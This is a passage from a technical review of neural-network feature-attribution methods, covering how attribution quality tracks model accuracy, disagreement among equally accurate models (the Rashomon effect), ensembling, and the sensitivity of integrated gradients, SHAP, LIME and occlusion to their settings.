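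The COVID-19 and pet results are an extreme case of this. With only 11 networks and almost all AUROCs between 0.98 and 1.00, a link between accuracy and attribution quality could hardly have shown up, even if it were strong over a wider range. The results are good evidence that a bigger network doesn't guarantee a better heatmap, but they cannot show whether attributions improve as a network goes from bad to good.

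The trade-off that Hesse and colleagues found is harder to dismiss, because low statistical power would hide a trend, not produce a consistent one in the opposite direction. It resembles the right-hand side of the invented table and agrees with a less prominent finding from 2020 that simpler networks had better attributions. But the networks' accuracies range only from 68% to 83%, and their designs differ, so we can't infer from it how attributions change when networks of the same design learn their task better or worse.

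### Networks at different stages of training

Göller, Amjad and colleagues (2026), in *How a Model's Architecture and Performance Influences Explainability*, covered nearly the whole range of accuracy. They trained three designs (VGG16, ResNet50 and the more modern ConvNeXt-Tiny) from scratch on three sets of 80 ImageNet classes. They saved ten versions from each training run, with accuracies from about 10% to 80%, which gave 90 networks. The least accurate were much worse than any of the networks in the other image studies, but even they had learned something, since guessing would be right 1.25% of the time.

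For Grad-CAM, the correlation between the scores and the changes in the output after deletion showed no consistent trend with accuracy in any of the three designs. Range restriction cannot explain this. Differences in confidence cannot explain it either, because a correlation does not depend on the scale of the output. But the networks had no extra training on images with deleted parts, so their responses to these unfamiliar inputs may have obscured a trend.

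A second method, CRAFT, did improve on two measures. It finds recurring patterns in a network's activations, such as a texture or a body part, and scores how much each pattern affects the prediction. As ResNet50 and ConvNeXt-Tiny became more accurate, removing the highest-scoring patterns reduced their accuracy more, both immediately and after retraining. VGG16 showed no meaningful change. Some of the improvement may be automatic, because a network that is right 80% of the time can lose more accuracy than one that is right 10% of the time. But VGG16 also became more accurate without a similar rise, so this is probably only part of the explanation. CRAFT's correlation score, which should be less affected by this problem, had no consistent trend.

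Grad-CAM's heatmaps also became more concentrated as accuracy rose, especially for VGG16. In VGG16 and ResNet50, they became more sensitive to small changes in the image during training. The paper's abstract describes sensitivity as falling during training in the two more complex designs, but the detailed results show it rising or staying flat.

Grad-CAM's flat result is compatible with the high PARC scores from 2020, because Göller's test measures faithfulness to the model rather than agreement with a ground truth. A method that describes every network equally well should produce a flat result, but an unreliable method could too.

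The tabular results and Hesse's also measure faithfulness to the model, so the same distinction applies to them. The two studies that use outlines are closer to the 2020 design, but accuracy varied little in Cedro and Chlebus's study, and the networks that Nourelahi and colleagues tested differed in how they were built and trained. None of the five studies took a single network design from useless to accurate and compared its attributions with a known cause. Göller's 90 networks would be a good starting point if researchers replaced the photographs with synthetic images, in which they can decide which pixels determine the label.

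## Should equally accurate models receive the same attributions?

The consistency criterion from 2020 concerns networks that predict about equally well. Suppose a chemist trains ten networks to detect toxic molecules, all ten are 96% accurate, and an attribution method highlights a nitro group for six of the networks and a chlorine atom for the other four. The method may be unreliable, or six networks may rely on the nitro group and four on the chlorine. In the second case, a method that gave all ten the same heatmap would be wrong about some of them.

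*Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling* (Ley, Tang and colleagues, 2023) treats differences in attributions between equally accurate models as a problem to fix. Its example is a bank that refuses someone a loan. A network that differs only in its random seed, the number that sets its starting weights, might have approved the loan, with a different explanation. If the bank retrains its network regularly, the explanation can change even though the applicant's finances have not.

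The opposing view starts from the Rashomon effect, in which many different models fit the same data about equally well. Leo Breiman introduced the term to the field in 2001, and it comes from Akira Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same events. According to *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025), Breiman had already pointed out that such models can give the input features different importance scores. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025) reviews 80 papers on the subject and cites eight studies in which equally good models often received conflicting attributions. If the models use different features, faithful attributions have to differ too.

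### Two features that are always equal

Suppose that two binary features, x₁ and x₂, equal each other in every example, and that the label equals their shared value. One model outputs x₁, another outputs x₂, and a third outputs their average. All three are right on every example. The table gives their IG attributions for the input (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0), and their outputs for (1, 0), which never occurs in the data.

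| Model | Output for (1, 1) | IG attribution for (1, 1) | Output for (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| x₂ | 1 | (0, 1) | 0 |
| (x₁ + x₂)/2 | 1 | (1/2, 1/2) | 1/2 |

IG describes each of the three models correctly, and the three attributions differ. A method that gave the first two models the same attribution would be wrong about at least one of them. Their correct attributions, (1, 0) and (0, 1), are 2 apart when we sum the absolute differences across features, so by the triangle inequality the errors of any shared attribution total at least 2. Giving both models (1, 0) puts the whole error on the second model, and giving both (1/2, 1/2) splits it equally.

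The Shapley values that Chen and colleagues call true to the data split the credit equally between x₁ and x₂ for both models, whichever feature each model uses. This equal split is useful for describing the data, but a developer who wants to know what will happen if x₂ stops matching x₁ needs attributions that differ between the models.

There are many more than three such models. Any model that outputs w·x₁ + (1 − w)·x₂, with w between 0 and 1, is always right, and IG gives it the attribution (w, 1 − w). The importance of x₁ can therefore be anything from 0 to 1 without any change in accuracy. In 2019, Fisher, Rudin and Dominici proposed measuring how much a feature's importance varies across the Rashomon set, which contains all the models whose loss is within a small tolerance ε of the best one.

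### Agreement is different from consistency

Attributions can meet the 2020 criterion without agreeing, because the criterion compares only their accuracies. Suppose the example also has two irrelevant features, x₃ and x₄, and the ground truth consists of x₁ and x₂. IG scores for the first model are (1, 0, 0, 0). Of the four pairs of a relevant and an irrelevant feature, the relevant feature scores higher in two and ties in two, so the attribution AUROC is 0.75. By symmetry, it is also 0.75 for the second model. IG is therefore perfectly consistent by the 2020 definition, even though the two attributions have no important feature in common.

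Now suppose that only x₁ determines the label and x₂ is a shortcut. The first model's attribution AUROC rises to 1. For the second model, x₁ ranks below x₂ and ties with x₃ and x₄, which gives (0 + 1/2 + 1/2)/3, or 0.33. IG looks very inconsistent, although it is exactly right about both models. The 2020 criterion therefore penalizes a faithful method whenever some of the good models use a shortcut, and it can miss complete disagreement whenever the ground truth contains interchangeable parts.

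*On the Consistency of GNN Explainability Methods*, by Hajiramezanali, Maleki and colleagues, uses "consistency" in another sense. There, a method is consistent if it gives similar explanations when a graph changes slightly but the network's output does not. Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues called a similar property stability. This sense of consistency concerns two inputs to one network, so it has no bearing on whether two networks should receive the same attribution.

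### Thirty thousand small image networks

*On the Relationship Between Explanation and Prediction* (Karimi et al., 2022) examined how closely heatmaps follow predictions in 30,000 small convolutional networks with different hyperparameters. It used four attribution methods, including IG.

The team treated a change of hyperparameter like a treatment in a medical trial. For a given image, they measured how much the change affected the networks' predictions and how much it affected the heatmaps. If heatmaps follow predictions, a larger effect on the predictions should come with a larger effect on the heatmaps. A change that moves the probability of "cat" from 0.9 to 0.4 should alter the heatmap a lot, and one that moves it from 0.90 to 0.89 should barely alter it. Because researchers choose the settings before training, the heatmaps cannot influence the settings, so this is stronger evidence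 than comparing whatever networks happen to be available.

Karimi and colleagues distinguish two ways a hyperparameter can change a heatmap. It can do so indirectly, by changing the prediction, or directly, by changing the network's weights so that the network reaches the same prediction differently. The weaker the link between a hyperparameter's effects on predictions and on heatmaps, the more of the change in the heatmaps must have happened without a matching change in the predictions.

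The effects on predictions and heatmaps were only weakly correlated. The correlation peaked at about 0.5, so changes in prediction accounted for at most about a quarter of the variance in the changes to the heatmaps. When the team grouped the networks by accuracy, the correlation was even weaker among the most accurate ones, which people are most likely to use. The team concludes that the relation between explanation and prediction is far from ideal.

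A perfectly faithful method could produce the same pattern, so the result does not show that the four methods are unfaithful. Switching from the model that outputs x₁ to the model that outputs x₂ changes no prediction on the data but reverses IG's attribution. Replacing either model with one that always outputs 0 changes both the prediction for (1, 1) and the attribution. Across a wide range of accuracy, such comparisons would make changes in predictions and changes in attributions look related. Among models that are always right, predictions never change, so no relation could appear.

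Range restriction would have a similar effect. If the correlation is 0.5 over all the networks, and the predictions of the best group vary only a quarter as much, the range restriction formula gives an expected correlation of 0.14 in that group. Range restriction alone should therefore weaken the correlation somewhat in the best group.

Because the link between similar predictions and similar heatmaps is weak among the most accurate networks, a developer cannot assume that two good networks with similar predictions will have matching heatmaps. The weak link does not show that attributions are less accurate for these networks, since the comparison involves no ground truth.

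### Perfect accuracy on random graphs

In *Assessing the explainability of Graph Neural Networks in random graphs classification task*, Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov (2026) trained GCNs, GATs and GINs on tasks so easy that every network classified the graphs perfectly, which removed any differences in accuracy. They then used GNNExplainer to find out which node features mattered.

In one task, the networks had to tell Erdős–Rényi graphs, in which edges join random pairs of nodes, from Barabási–Albert graphs, which grow by attaching new nodes mostly to well-connected ones and so develop hubs. All the graphs had 300 nodes. Each node came with four features:

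- its degree, or number of neighbors
- the average degree of its neighbors
- its clustering coefficient, the share of pairs of its neighbors that are themselves connected
- its core number, the largest k for which the node belongs to a subgraph where every node has at least k neighbors

In network theory, the two kinds of graph differ mainly in their degree distributions, so Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov expected degree to be the most important feature. In most of the GCNs and GATs, degree was no more important than core number or average neighbor degree, and often less so. The importance scores also changed with the architecture, the number of layers (from one to four), the size of the node states and the random seed. Only the clustering coefficient had a stable score, which was low throughout.

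They call some of the changes between seeds extreme and write that such variation should not occur. But they concede that it has two possible causes. Different seeds may produce networks that rely on different features, or GNNExplainer's search may arrive at different answers.

There is reason to expect real differences between the networks, because features other than degree can also solve the task. In a Barabási–Albert graph where each new node attaches to three others, no subgraph can have four or more neighbors for every node, since its newest node connects to at most three older ones. Almost every node therefore has a core number of exactly 3. In an Erdős–Rényi graph with the same number of edges, the average node has six neighbors, but about 6% of the nodes, or 19 out of 300, have two or fewer and so have a core number below 3. A network that used only core numbers could therefore classify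 every graph correctly.

Degree may even be harder to use than average neighbor degree. The networks average the node states over the whole graph, and the average degree is nearly the same in both kinds of graph because they have about the same number of edges. To use degree, a network would need to detect the spread of the degrees. Average neighbor degree does not have this problem, since hubs are neighbors of many nodes and raise its average.

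A harder task used randomized copies of four real networks: the internet, US airports, human protein interactions and a web of trust between users of encryption software. Each network had 100 copies that kept only the number of nodes and edges (0k), 100 that also kept every node's degree (1k), and 100 that also kept how often nodes of each degree connect to each other (2k). Accuracy was again perfect, but the importance scores varied even more.

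The 1k and 2k graphs have identical degrees, so in theory average neighbor degree should separate them. But a graph network does not need that feature as an input, because it can calculate the average in one round of messages if each node sends its degree to its neighbors. Degree and average neighbor degree are then partly interchangeable, much like x₁ and x₂. This fits the results for the 1k versions of the airport network, where the importance of one feature tended to fall when that of the other rose, in all three architectures.

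This pattern suggests that at least some of the variation was real. GNNExplainer probably added to it, since it did badly on most of the hand-built molecular networks. Running the method several times on a single trained network would show how much of the variation comes from GNNExplainer's own search.

Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov draw the narrower conclusion that GNNExplainer's scores may reveal something about a particular network but cannot support general claims about which features distinguish one kind of graph from another. This conclusion holds whichever cause is responsible.

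### Which random choices matter

A single seed usually controls several kinds of randomness in training. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, varied three of them separately: the initial weights, the order of the training examples, and dropout, which switches off random units during training to prevent overfitting. For each of three tabular and two image datasets, and at each of four batch sizes, they trained 100 networks under each condition and another 100 with everything varying, for a total of 8,000 networks.

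They kept the networks in each pool of 100 that came within ε of the best accuracy, with ε between 0.1 and 3 percentage points. They then compared attributions for pairs of networks that predicted the same class for the same input. They measured agreement by top-k overlap, the share of the most important features that two attributions have in common. If each attribution has ten features in its top 10% and four of them are the same, the overlap is 0.4. Two random attributions would have an average overlap of 0.1, since each feature in one's top 10% has a 10% chance of being in the other's.

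The table gives the average accuracy and standard deviation for one tabular dataset (ISOLET, sound measurements of spoken letters) and one image dataset, both with a batch size of 32. The last column gives the general result for the tabular data.

| What varied | Accuracy on ISOLET (%) | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 (%) | Attribution overlap, tabular data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | 86.2 ± 1.6 | 86.7 ± 0.3 | Lower |
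| Order of examples | 86.4 ± 1.2 | 86.6 ± 0.3 | Higher |
| Dropout | 86.3 ± 0.9 | 86.8 ± 0.3 | Higher |
| All three | 86.4 ± 1.5 | 86.7 ± 0.4 | Lower |

Average accuracy was almost the same in every condition, but feature attributions differed most between networks with different initial weights. Varying everything at once gave similar results to varying the initial weights alone. The differences between conditions were much smaller on the image datasets. The trends were similar for plain gradients, IG, layer-wise relevance propagation and occlusion, which covers part of the input and records the change in the output.

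None of these four methods uses a random search, so the disagreement must come from the networks. Occlusion also doesn't use gradients, so the result is less likely to come from a quirk of gradients. Still, Apicella and colleagues caution that low overlap does not prove that two networks work differently.

On the image datasets, overlap hardly changed as ε grew to admit networks up to three points less accurate, so small differences in accuracy do not cause the disagreement. The size of the Rashomon set was also a poor predictor of disagreement. Varying the initial weights often left fewer tabular networks within ε of the best, but those networks disagreed more.

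One weakness of the design is that each condition held the other sources of randomness at a single value. For example, all the networks in the data-order condition started from the same initial weights. Their relatively high overlap might have been lower or higher with different initial weights, and only repeating the experiment with several sets of initial weights, each held fixed in turn, would show by how much.

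Two random selections of 10% of the features overlap by 10% on average, however many features there are. Having more features makes the overlap vary less from pair to pair but does not raise its average. This counts against Apicella and colleagues' suggestion that chance agreement may have raised the overlap on images because the top 10% of a CIFAR-10 image contains about 307 values, compared with a handful in a small table. Their other suggestion, that convolutional networks learn similar low-level features from any starting point, is more plausible, but they could not test it because they used a different architecture for images than for tables.

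### When disagreement counts against a method

Disagreement between attributions is evidence against a method only if the networks use the same features. Researchers can make this likely by building a task in which one feature, x₁, determines the label and every other feature is independent of x₁. A network then cannot predict well without x₁. The balanced molecular tasks from 2020 were an attempt at this, but other fragments in the molecules still correlated with the label. This is one reason the variation across the best of the team's 195 configurations is hard to interpret.

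Even a task with one cause does not guarantee that attributions will agree. Let both features be 0 or 1, with all four combinations in the data, and compare the models

F = x₁ and G = x₁(1 − 2x₂)²

When x₂ is 0 or 1, the squared term equals 1, so the two models give the same output for every possible input. For the input (1, 1) and baseline (0, 0), IG gives F the attribution (1, 0). For G, the gradient for x₁ along the path is (1 − 2α)², which integrates to 1/3, and the gradient for x₂ is −4α(1 − 2α), which integrates to 2/3. IG therefore gives most of the credit to x₂, which never affects the output for any possible input. Occlusion gives both models (1, 0), because setting x₂ to zero does not change either model's output. Here the inconsistency does count against IG, at least for someone who only cares about possible inputs.

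Plain gradients are even less constrained. *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (Black, Leino and Fredrikson, 2021) proves that for any two-class classifier, another exists that predicts the same labels everywhere but can have almost any gradients outside a thin band around the decision boundary. The proof takes a bounded function with the desired gradients and shifts it up by a constant where the label should be positive and down where it should be negative, which leaves its gradients unchanged outside the band.

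For example, let the label be positive when x₁ is above zero, and take sin(x₂) as the unrelated function. The new classifier's score is sin(x₂) + 2 when x₁ is positive and sin(x₂) − 2 when x₁ is negative, with a steep ramp between them. Since the sine stays between −1 and 1, the sign of the score always matches the label. Away from the ramp, the gradient with respect to x₁ is zero, so x₂ gets all the credit. This correctly reflects how the score varies with x₂, but not how the label depends only on x₁. IG would credit x₁ if its path crossed the ramp, but would give it no credit if the baseline were on the same side as the input.

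The theorem shows what is possible, but trained networks need not behave this way. On a dataset of German credit applications, however, Black and colleagues found that networks of similar accuracy shared fewer than two of their five most important features on average. Credit data contains many correlated features, so the low overlap could reflect real differences in which features the networks use, arbitrary differences in their gradients, or both.

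Changing the data can help tell these apart. In the two-feature example, the input (1, 0) makes one model output 1 and the other 0, as their attributions imply. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) applies this idea to policies, models that choose a series of actions. The researchers used a model checker, a program that works through every situation a policy can reach, to confirm that a set of policies behaved identically in their original environment. The policies' attributions differed, and their behavior changed when conditions changed. The researchers propose this as an objective way to judge explanations of policies that otherwise look the same.

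Diverging behavior proves that the policies differed internally. To prove that the attributions described the difference correctly, the behavior has to diverge in the way they predict. If one policy's attribution highlights a fuel gauge and another's does not, a false reading on the gauge should affect the first policy more.

A fair test of an attribution method would need two groups of networks. Researchers could train one group on data in which x₁ predicts the label and x₂ is random, and the other with the roles reversed. They could then explain both groups' predictions for inputs where x₁ and x₂ are equal. A good method should give similar attributions within each group and different attributions between the groups. The 2020 consistency test checks only for similarity within a group, which a method could achieve by ignoring the network. PGExplainer came close to failing to distinguish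 between groups when it highlighted the same motifs in a network trained on clean data and one trained on biased data.

### Averaging over models

Many researchers deal with disagreement by combining models. Suppose each network in a collection uses either x₁ or x₂, with equal probability. The score for x₁ in one network is 0 or 1, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The average score over K networks has a standard deviation of 0.5/√K, which is 0.16 for ten networks and 0.05 for 100. Two people who each train 100 networks will therefore get nearly the same average attribution, close to (1/2, 1/2).

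Across seven datasets, Black and colleagues found that simple ensembles, which combine the outputs of several networks, on average doubled the agreement between attributions on key measures. They also designed selective ensembles, which abstain when the vote is too close. With ten networks and a 5% significance threshold, a 9–1 vote is decisive (p = 0.02), but the ensemble abstains after an 8–2 vote (p = 0.11). Selective ensembles of ten networks abstained on only 1–5% of examples in most cases and otherwise gave the same predictions whichever networks they contained. The mathematical guarantee covers only the predictions, so the attributions can still differ.

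Ley and colleagues looked for ways to get the same benefit from fewer networks. They trained 1,000 networks on each of five financial datasets, changing only the initial weights, and compared the top features of different ensembles. One technique adds random noise to the weights of several copies of each network. Another finds a curved path of low loss between the weights of two trained networks and takes additional networks from points along it. Combining the techniques improved agreement up to five times as much as ordinary ensembling with the same number of trained networks, without lowering test accuracy.

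Averaging removes only the errors that differ from one network to the next. *Is Attention Interpretation?* (2022) tested this on networks that classify sets of items, with attention weights as the attributions. On one synthetic task, 5.3% of the configurations gave bad explanations. Combining 20 networks with the same configuration left this rate unchanged, but combining 20 with different configurations reduced it to zero. The bad explanations must have come mostly from the hyperparameters, which networks with the same configuration share.

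Whether an averaged attribution is faithful depends on which model people use. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so the mean of several networks' IG attributions is the IG attribution of a model that averages their outputs. If a bank makes its decisions with that averaged model, the attribution is as faithful as IG can make it. If the bank uses a single network that relies only on x₁, the averaged attribution of (1/2, 1/2) is wrong for that network, and an applicant who improved x₂ would gain nothing.

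The average also hides how much attributions vary between networks. An average of (1/2, 1/2) could come from networks that all use both features equally or from networks that each use only one. Apicella and colleagues recommend publishing a measure of spread with the average, such as the standard deviation across networks or how often each feature appears among the most important. Here the standard deviation is 0 if every network uses both features equally and 0.5 if half use only the first and half use only the second. A large spread across the chemist's ten networks would be a reason to test some molecules that have the nitro group but no chlorine and others that have chlorine but no nitro group.

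## How much the attribution method's own settings change the result

Attribution methods have hyperparameters too. IG needs a baseline and a number of steps, SmoothGrad needs a noise level and a number of noisy copies, and occlusion needs a patch size. The 2020 consistency test measured how much attribution accuracy changed across 195 configurations of the networks' hyperparameters, but it kept each method's settings fixed, so it doesn't show how much those settings affect accuracy.

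A reviewer of Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues' paper warned against comparing methods on one fixed group of settings. The reviewer cited *SAM* (2020), by Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen, which found that heatmaps can be very sensitive to such settings.

The team replied that only IG and SmoothGrad had hyperparameters in their experiments, and that they had tried several settings for each. IG was unreliable with too few steps, and SmoothGrad could get worse when badly tuned. No new setting beat the results they had already reported.

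This is a good answer to the worry that poor settings had held the two methods back, but it shows little about how much their scores vary between reasonable settings, which matters more for consistency. The team had also chosen SmoothGrad's noise level (0.15) and number of copies (100) to maximize its attribution AUROC on the benzene task. A chemist with a real problem has no ground truth to tune on and could easily choose worse settings. Grad-CAM can also use either the last layer or an average over all layers, but Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues treated these as two separate methods.

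### Image heatmaps under different settings

Bansal and colleagues studied seven attribution methods on GoogLeNet, ResNet-50 and adversarially trained versions of both. They used 1,735 ImageNet photographs that all four networks classified correctly. For each photograph, they changed one of the attribution method's settings at a time and measured how similar the resulting heatmaps were and how much the heatmaps' accuracy varied.

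The table shows the results for the two versions of ResNet-50. Similarity is 1 for identical heatmaps. Localization error measures how badly a heatmap locates the main object, and the number after ± is each photograph's standard deviation as the setting changes, averaged over all photographs. The Meaningful Perturbation method searches for the smallest area that must be blurred to remove the prediction.

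| Setting varied | Similarity, ordinary | Similarity, adversarially trained | Localization error, ordinary | Localization error, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad, number of copies | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.26 ± 0.11 | 0.26 ± 0.06 |
| Occlusion, patch of 52 to 54 pixels | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.46 ± 0.12 | 0.37 ± 0.07 |
| Occlusion, patch of 5 to 53 pixels | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.42 ± 0.28 | 0.35 ± 0.21 |
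| LIME, random seed | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.30 ± 0.16 | 0.33 ± 0.14 |
| Meaningful Perturbation, random seed | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.27 ± 0.19 | 0.29 ± 0.09 |

Changing the patch size by even one pixel noticeably affected how well occlusion located the object. No single patch size suits every picture. When a tennis ball was drawn 84 pixels wide, patches of up to 29 pixels produced a blank heatmap because they covered too little of the ball to affect the prediction. When the ball was only 19 pixels wide, large patches highlighted an area bigger than the ball.

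How much the settings matter also depends on the network. Across four settings and three measures of accuracy, the scores varied 2.4 times less for the adversarially trained networks, but these networks were much less accurate classifiers (56% against 76% for ResNet-50).

Averages over a dataset hide much of this variation. With LIME on the ordinary ResNet-50, changing the seed moved the insertion score of a single photograph by about 0.042 (one standard deviation). If these changes are independent between photographs, the average over 1,735 photographs moves by only 0.042/√1735, or 0.001. Changing the number of regions LIME divides each picture into affects the photographs more systematically, and it moved the average 130 times as much as changing the seed did. The attribution accuracies in the 2020 consistency test are also averages over a test set, so they could look steady even if the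 heatmap for a particular molecule changed a lot.

The experiments provide little evidence about how IG's settings affect its results, because Bansal and colleagues always used 100 steps and varied only the number of trials they averaged over. Each trial had its own baseline.

### IG's baseline

For F = x₁·x₂ at the input (1, 1), IG's scores are (1/2, 1/2) from the baseline (0, 0) but (0, 1) from the baseline (1, 0). From (1, 0), x₁ is already at its final value, so its score is zero whatever the gradient. The gradient with respect to x₂ equals x₁, which stays at 1 while x₂ goes from 0 to 1, so x₂ gets a score of 1. Both pairs of scores add up to the change in output, and both are correct for their baseline.

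The choice of baseline can also change attribution accuracy, even though the network stays the same. If we add an irrelevant feature x₃ and take x₁ and x₂ as the ground truth, the baseline (0, 0, 0) gives scores of (1/2, 1/2, 0) and an attribution AUROC of 1. The baseline (1, 0, 0) gives scores of (0, 1, 0), so x₁ ties with x₃ and the AUROC falls to 0.75.

Integrated gradients (IG) assigns a score of zero to any feature that equals its baseline value. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) points out that features near zero can therefore hardly appear in a heatmap with a zero baseline. With a black baseline, for example, the black pixels of a black cat score zero even if the network relies on them.

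Sundararajan and colleagues recommend that integrated gradients (IG) use a baseline with an output near zero and no signal. A near-zero output alone is not enough, because someone could slightly alter a picture of a microscope so that its score for "elephant" is zero. If that picture were the baseline, the attributions could reflect it as well as the input. Black images and random noise can both meet the two conditions, but changing from a zero baseline to noise moved IG from fifth place to first on the ordinary ResNet-50 in Hesse and colleagues' benchmark.

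The baseline does not always matter this much. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) compared several baselines for a text model and found that they performed very similarly.

### IG's number of steps

To approximate IG's integral, Sundararajan and colleagues divide the path into m equal steps and take the gradient at the end of each one.

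Let F(x) = min(x, 1), with baseline 0 and input x = 10. The output rises from 0 to 1, so the true attribution is 1, but the whole rise occurs in the first tenth of the path. With five steps, the method evaluates the gradient at x = 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, where the function is flat, so the estimated attribution is 0.

With 100 steps, the method takes the gradient at x = 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 10. The slope is 1 at the first nine points. The tenth is at the kink, x = 1, where the slope is undefined and software has to pick a value. If it picks 0, the estimate is 10 × 9/100 = 0.9. With 200 steps, it is 0.95. Taking the gradient at the midpoint of each of the 100 steps would give exactly 1, so the result depends on where the points are as well as how many there are.

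Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum of the integrated gradients (IG) scores within 5% of the change in output, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network because it was highly nonlinear. A consistency test that uses the same number of steps for every network could therefore make IG look inconsistent only because some networks need more steps.

Checking that the scores add up to the change in output catches the error in the example above, but it can miss errors that cancel. Suppose F = min(x₁, 1) − min(x₂, 1) and the input is (10, 10). The true scores are 1 and −1, and the output is 0 at both the baseline and the input. With five steps, both features get a score of 0. Both scores are wrong, but they pass the check because they add up to 0, which is the change in output.

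*GNN-VIEW* (2026), which presents a tool for inspecting graph networks that model the Earth system, adds a second check that compares the attributions from m steps with those from 2m. This check can also fail if m is too small. In the example, ten steps still give both features a score of 0 if the slope at the kink counts as 0. At 20 steps, the scores change to 0.5 and −0.5, which reveals the problem.

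### Networks trained to suit the baseline

Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues used a blank graph as IG's baseline, with every atom and bond assigned the type "unspecified". Because "unspecified" is its own category, every real atom differs from the baseline and can receive credit.

An ordinary network is not trained on blank graphs, so its output for one could be almost anything. If it gave a molecule a probability of 0.98 and the blank version 0.97, IG's scores would add up to only 0.01, and the fragment that determines the label might get hardly any credit. This could happen if the network classified some positive molecules by their shape, which the blank graph shares.

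The team added randomly labeled blank graphs to the training data to prevent this. If half of these labels are positive, the average loss for a predicted probability p is

−½ ln p − ½ ln(1 − p)

which is lowest at p = 0.5. A network that has learned this gives blank graphs an even chance, so the scores for a molecule with a probability of 0.98 add up to 0.48. For a rule that requires two fragments, about 1,080 of the 4,320 training molecules are positive, so blank copies of 20% of them would add 216 graphs, or 5% of the enlarged training set.

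This makes IG's scores easier to interpret, but the team adapted the networks to the method. Sundararajan and colleagues had counted it as an advantage that IG requires no changes to the network. The extra training discourages networks from relying on a molecule's shape alone, so it may change what they learn as well as the scores IG gives. The 2020 results may therefore overstate how well IG explains a network that is already in use. The other methods ran on the same networks, so the blank graphs could have helped or hurt them too. Training each network with and without blank graphs would show how large these effects are.

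Matuszek and colleagues didn't need this step for their hand-built networks. An atom whose features are all zero cannot send or receive messages in those networks, so the output for a blank molecule is always 0. A trained network's output for a blank molecule usually isn't guaranteed to be 0.

### Retraining the model or rerunning the explainer

SHAP methods estimate Shapley values by filling in hidden features from a background sample, usually rows of the training data. The choice of sample is a setting much like IG's baseline. Suppose F = x₁ + x₂ and the input is (1, 1). Each feature's Shapley value is its own value minus its average in the background. If the averages are 0.4 and 0.5, the scores are 0.6 and 0.5, so x₁ ranks first. Another sample might have averages of 0.5 and 0.4, which would put x₂ first. Such reversals are easy to produce, because for features with a standard deviation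 of 1, the average of 100 random rows has a standard error of 0.1.

In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared this source of variation with retraining. They retrained each model with five seeds while keeping the explainer's settings fixed, then kept one trained model and drew five background samples of 100 rows. The table gives their results for Kernel SHAP on a transformer for tabular data. The two middle columns are for pairs of runs on the same trained model, and the last column gives the general pattern across five types of model.

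| Dataset | Rows | Top three features differ | Top feature differs | Larger source of disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 392 | 30% | 5.9% | Retraining |
| German Credit | 988 | 28% | 4.4% | Retraining |
| Give Me Some Credit | 45,000 | 49% | 42.9% | Explainer |
| ACS Income | 45,960 | 24% | not given | Explainer |

In one case from the German Credit dataset, the model gave an applicant a 94% probability of being a bad credit risk. For this same model and prediction, one run of the attribution method listed loan size, existing credit lines and loan duration as the main reasons, while another listed savings, checking account status and credit history.

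Kernel SHAP also chooses at random which groups of features to hide, and Hwang and colleagues caution that they could not fully control this. It should matter less for Give Me Some Credit, which has ten features and therefore 1,024 possible groups, because the method can evaluate all of them within its sampling limit. German Credit has 16 features and 65,536 possible groups, so its results mix the two kinds of randomness.

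A larger background sample made the explanations more consistent. On Give Me Some Credit, the share of explanation pairs with different top-three features fell from 49% to 19% when the sample grew from 100 rows to 1,600. Replacing random rows with cluster centers made the explanations much more stable, but not more accurate. For a decision tree on the same data, the top three features calculated with cluster centers differed from those calculated with the full training set in 89% of comparisons, compared with 6% for random rows.

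If a researcher compares retrained models and draws a new background sample for each one, some of the disagreement between their attributions comes from the samples. Suppose the variance of a feature's score is 0.05 across retrained models with new samples, and 0.04 across new samples for one model. If the two effects are independent and additive, retraining accounts for only 0.01 of the 0.05.

### What a consistency test should vary

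Some settings only control numerical error, such as the number of steps in IG or the number of noisy copies in SmoothGrad. A fair test should increase these for each network until the individual scores stop changing. It should report how many steps or copies were needed, and how far the sum of IG's scores is from the difference in the network's output between the input and the baseline. Treating five-step IG as an equally valid option would only measure the error of a poor approximation.

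Baselines, noise levels and patch sizes are different, because no amount of computation makes one of them correct. Researchers should choose several defensible options in advance and try each one on every network. Here is an invented result for one method:

| Attribution AUROC | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First baseline | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Second baseline | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.74 |

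With only the first baseline, the method looks very consistent, with a range of 0.02, but changing the baseline lowers every score by about 0.2. The researchers should report the two kinds of variation separately, since a user may be free to choose the baseline but not the network. They should also repeat any random steps on the same network and report the spread for individual inputs as well as for the average. If they tune a setting with ground truth, they should use tasks left out of the comparison.

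CAM has no steps, baseline or random sample, so its scores would vary only with the network. Testing methods under different settings would probably widen CAM's lead over IG in consistency. Gradient times input would benefit in the same way, although it was less accurate than IG in 2020.
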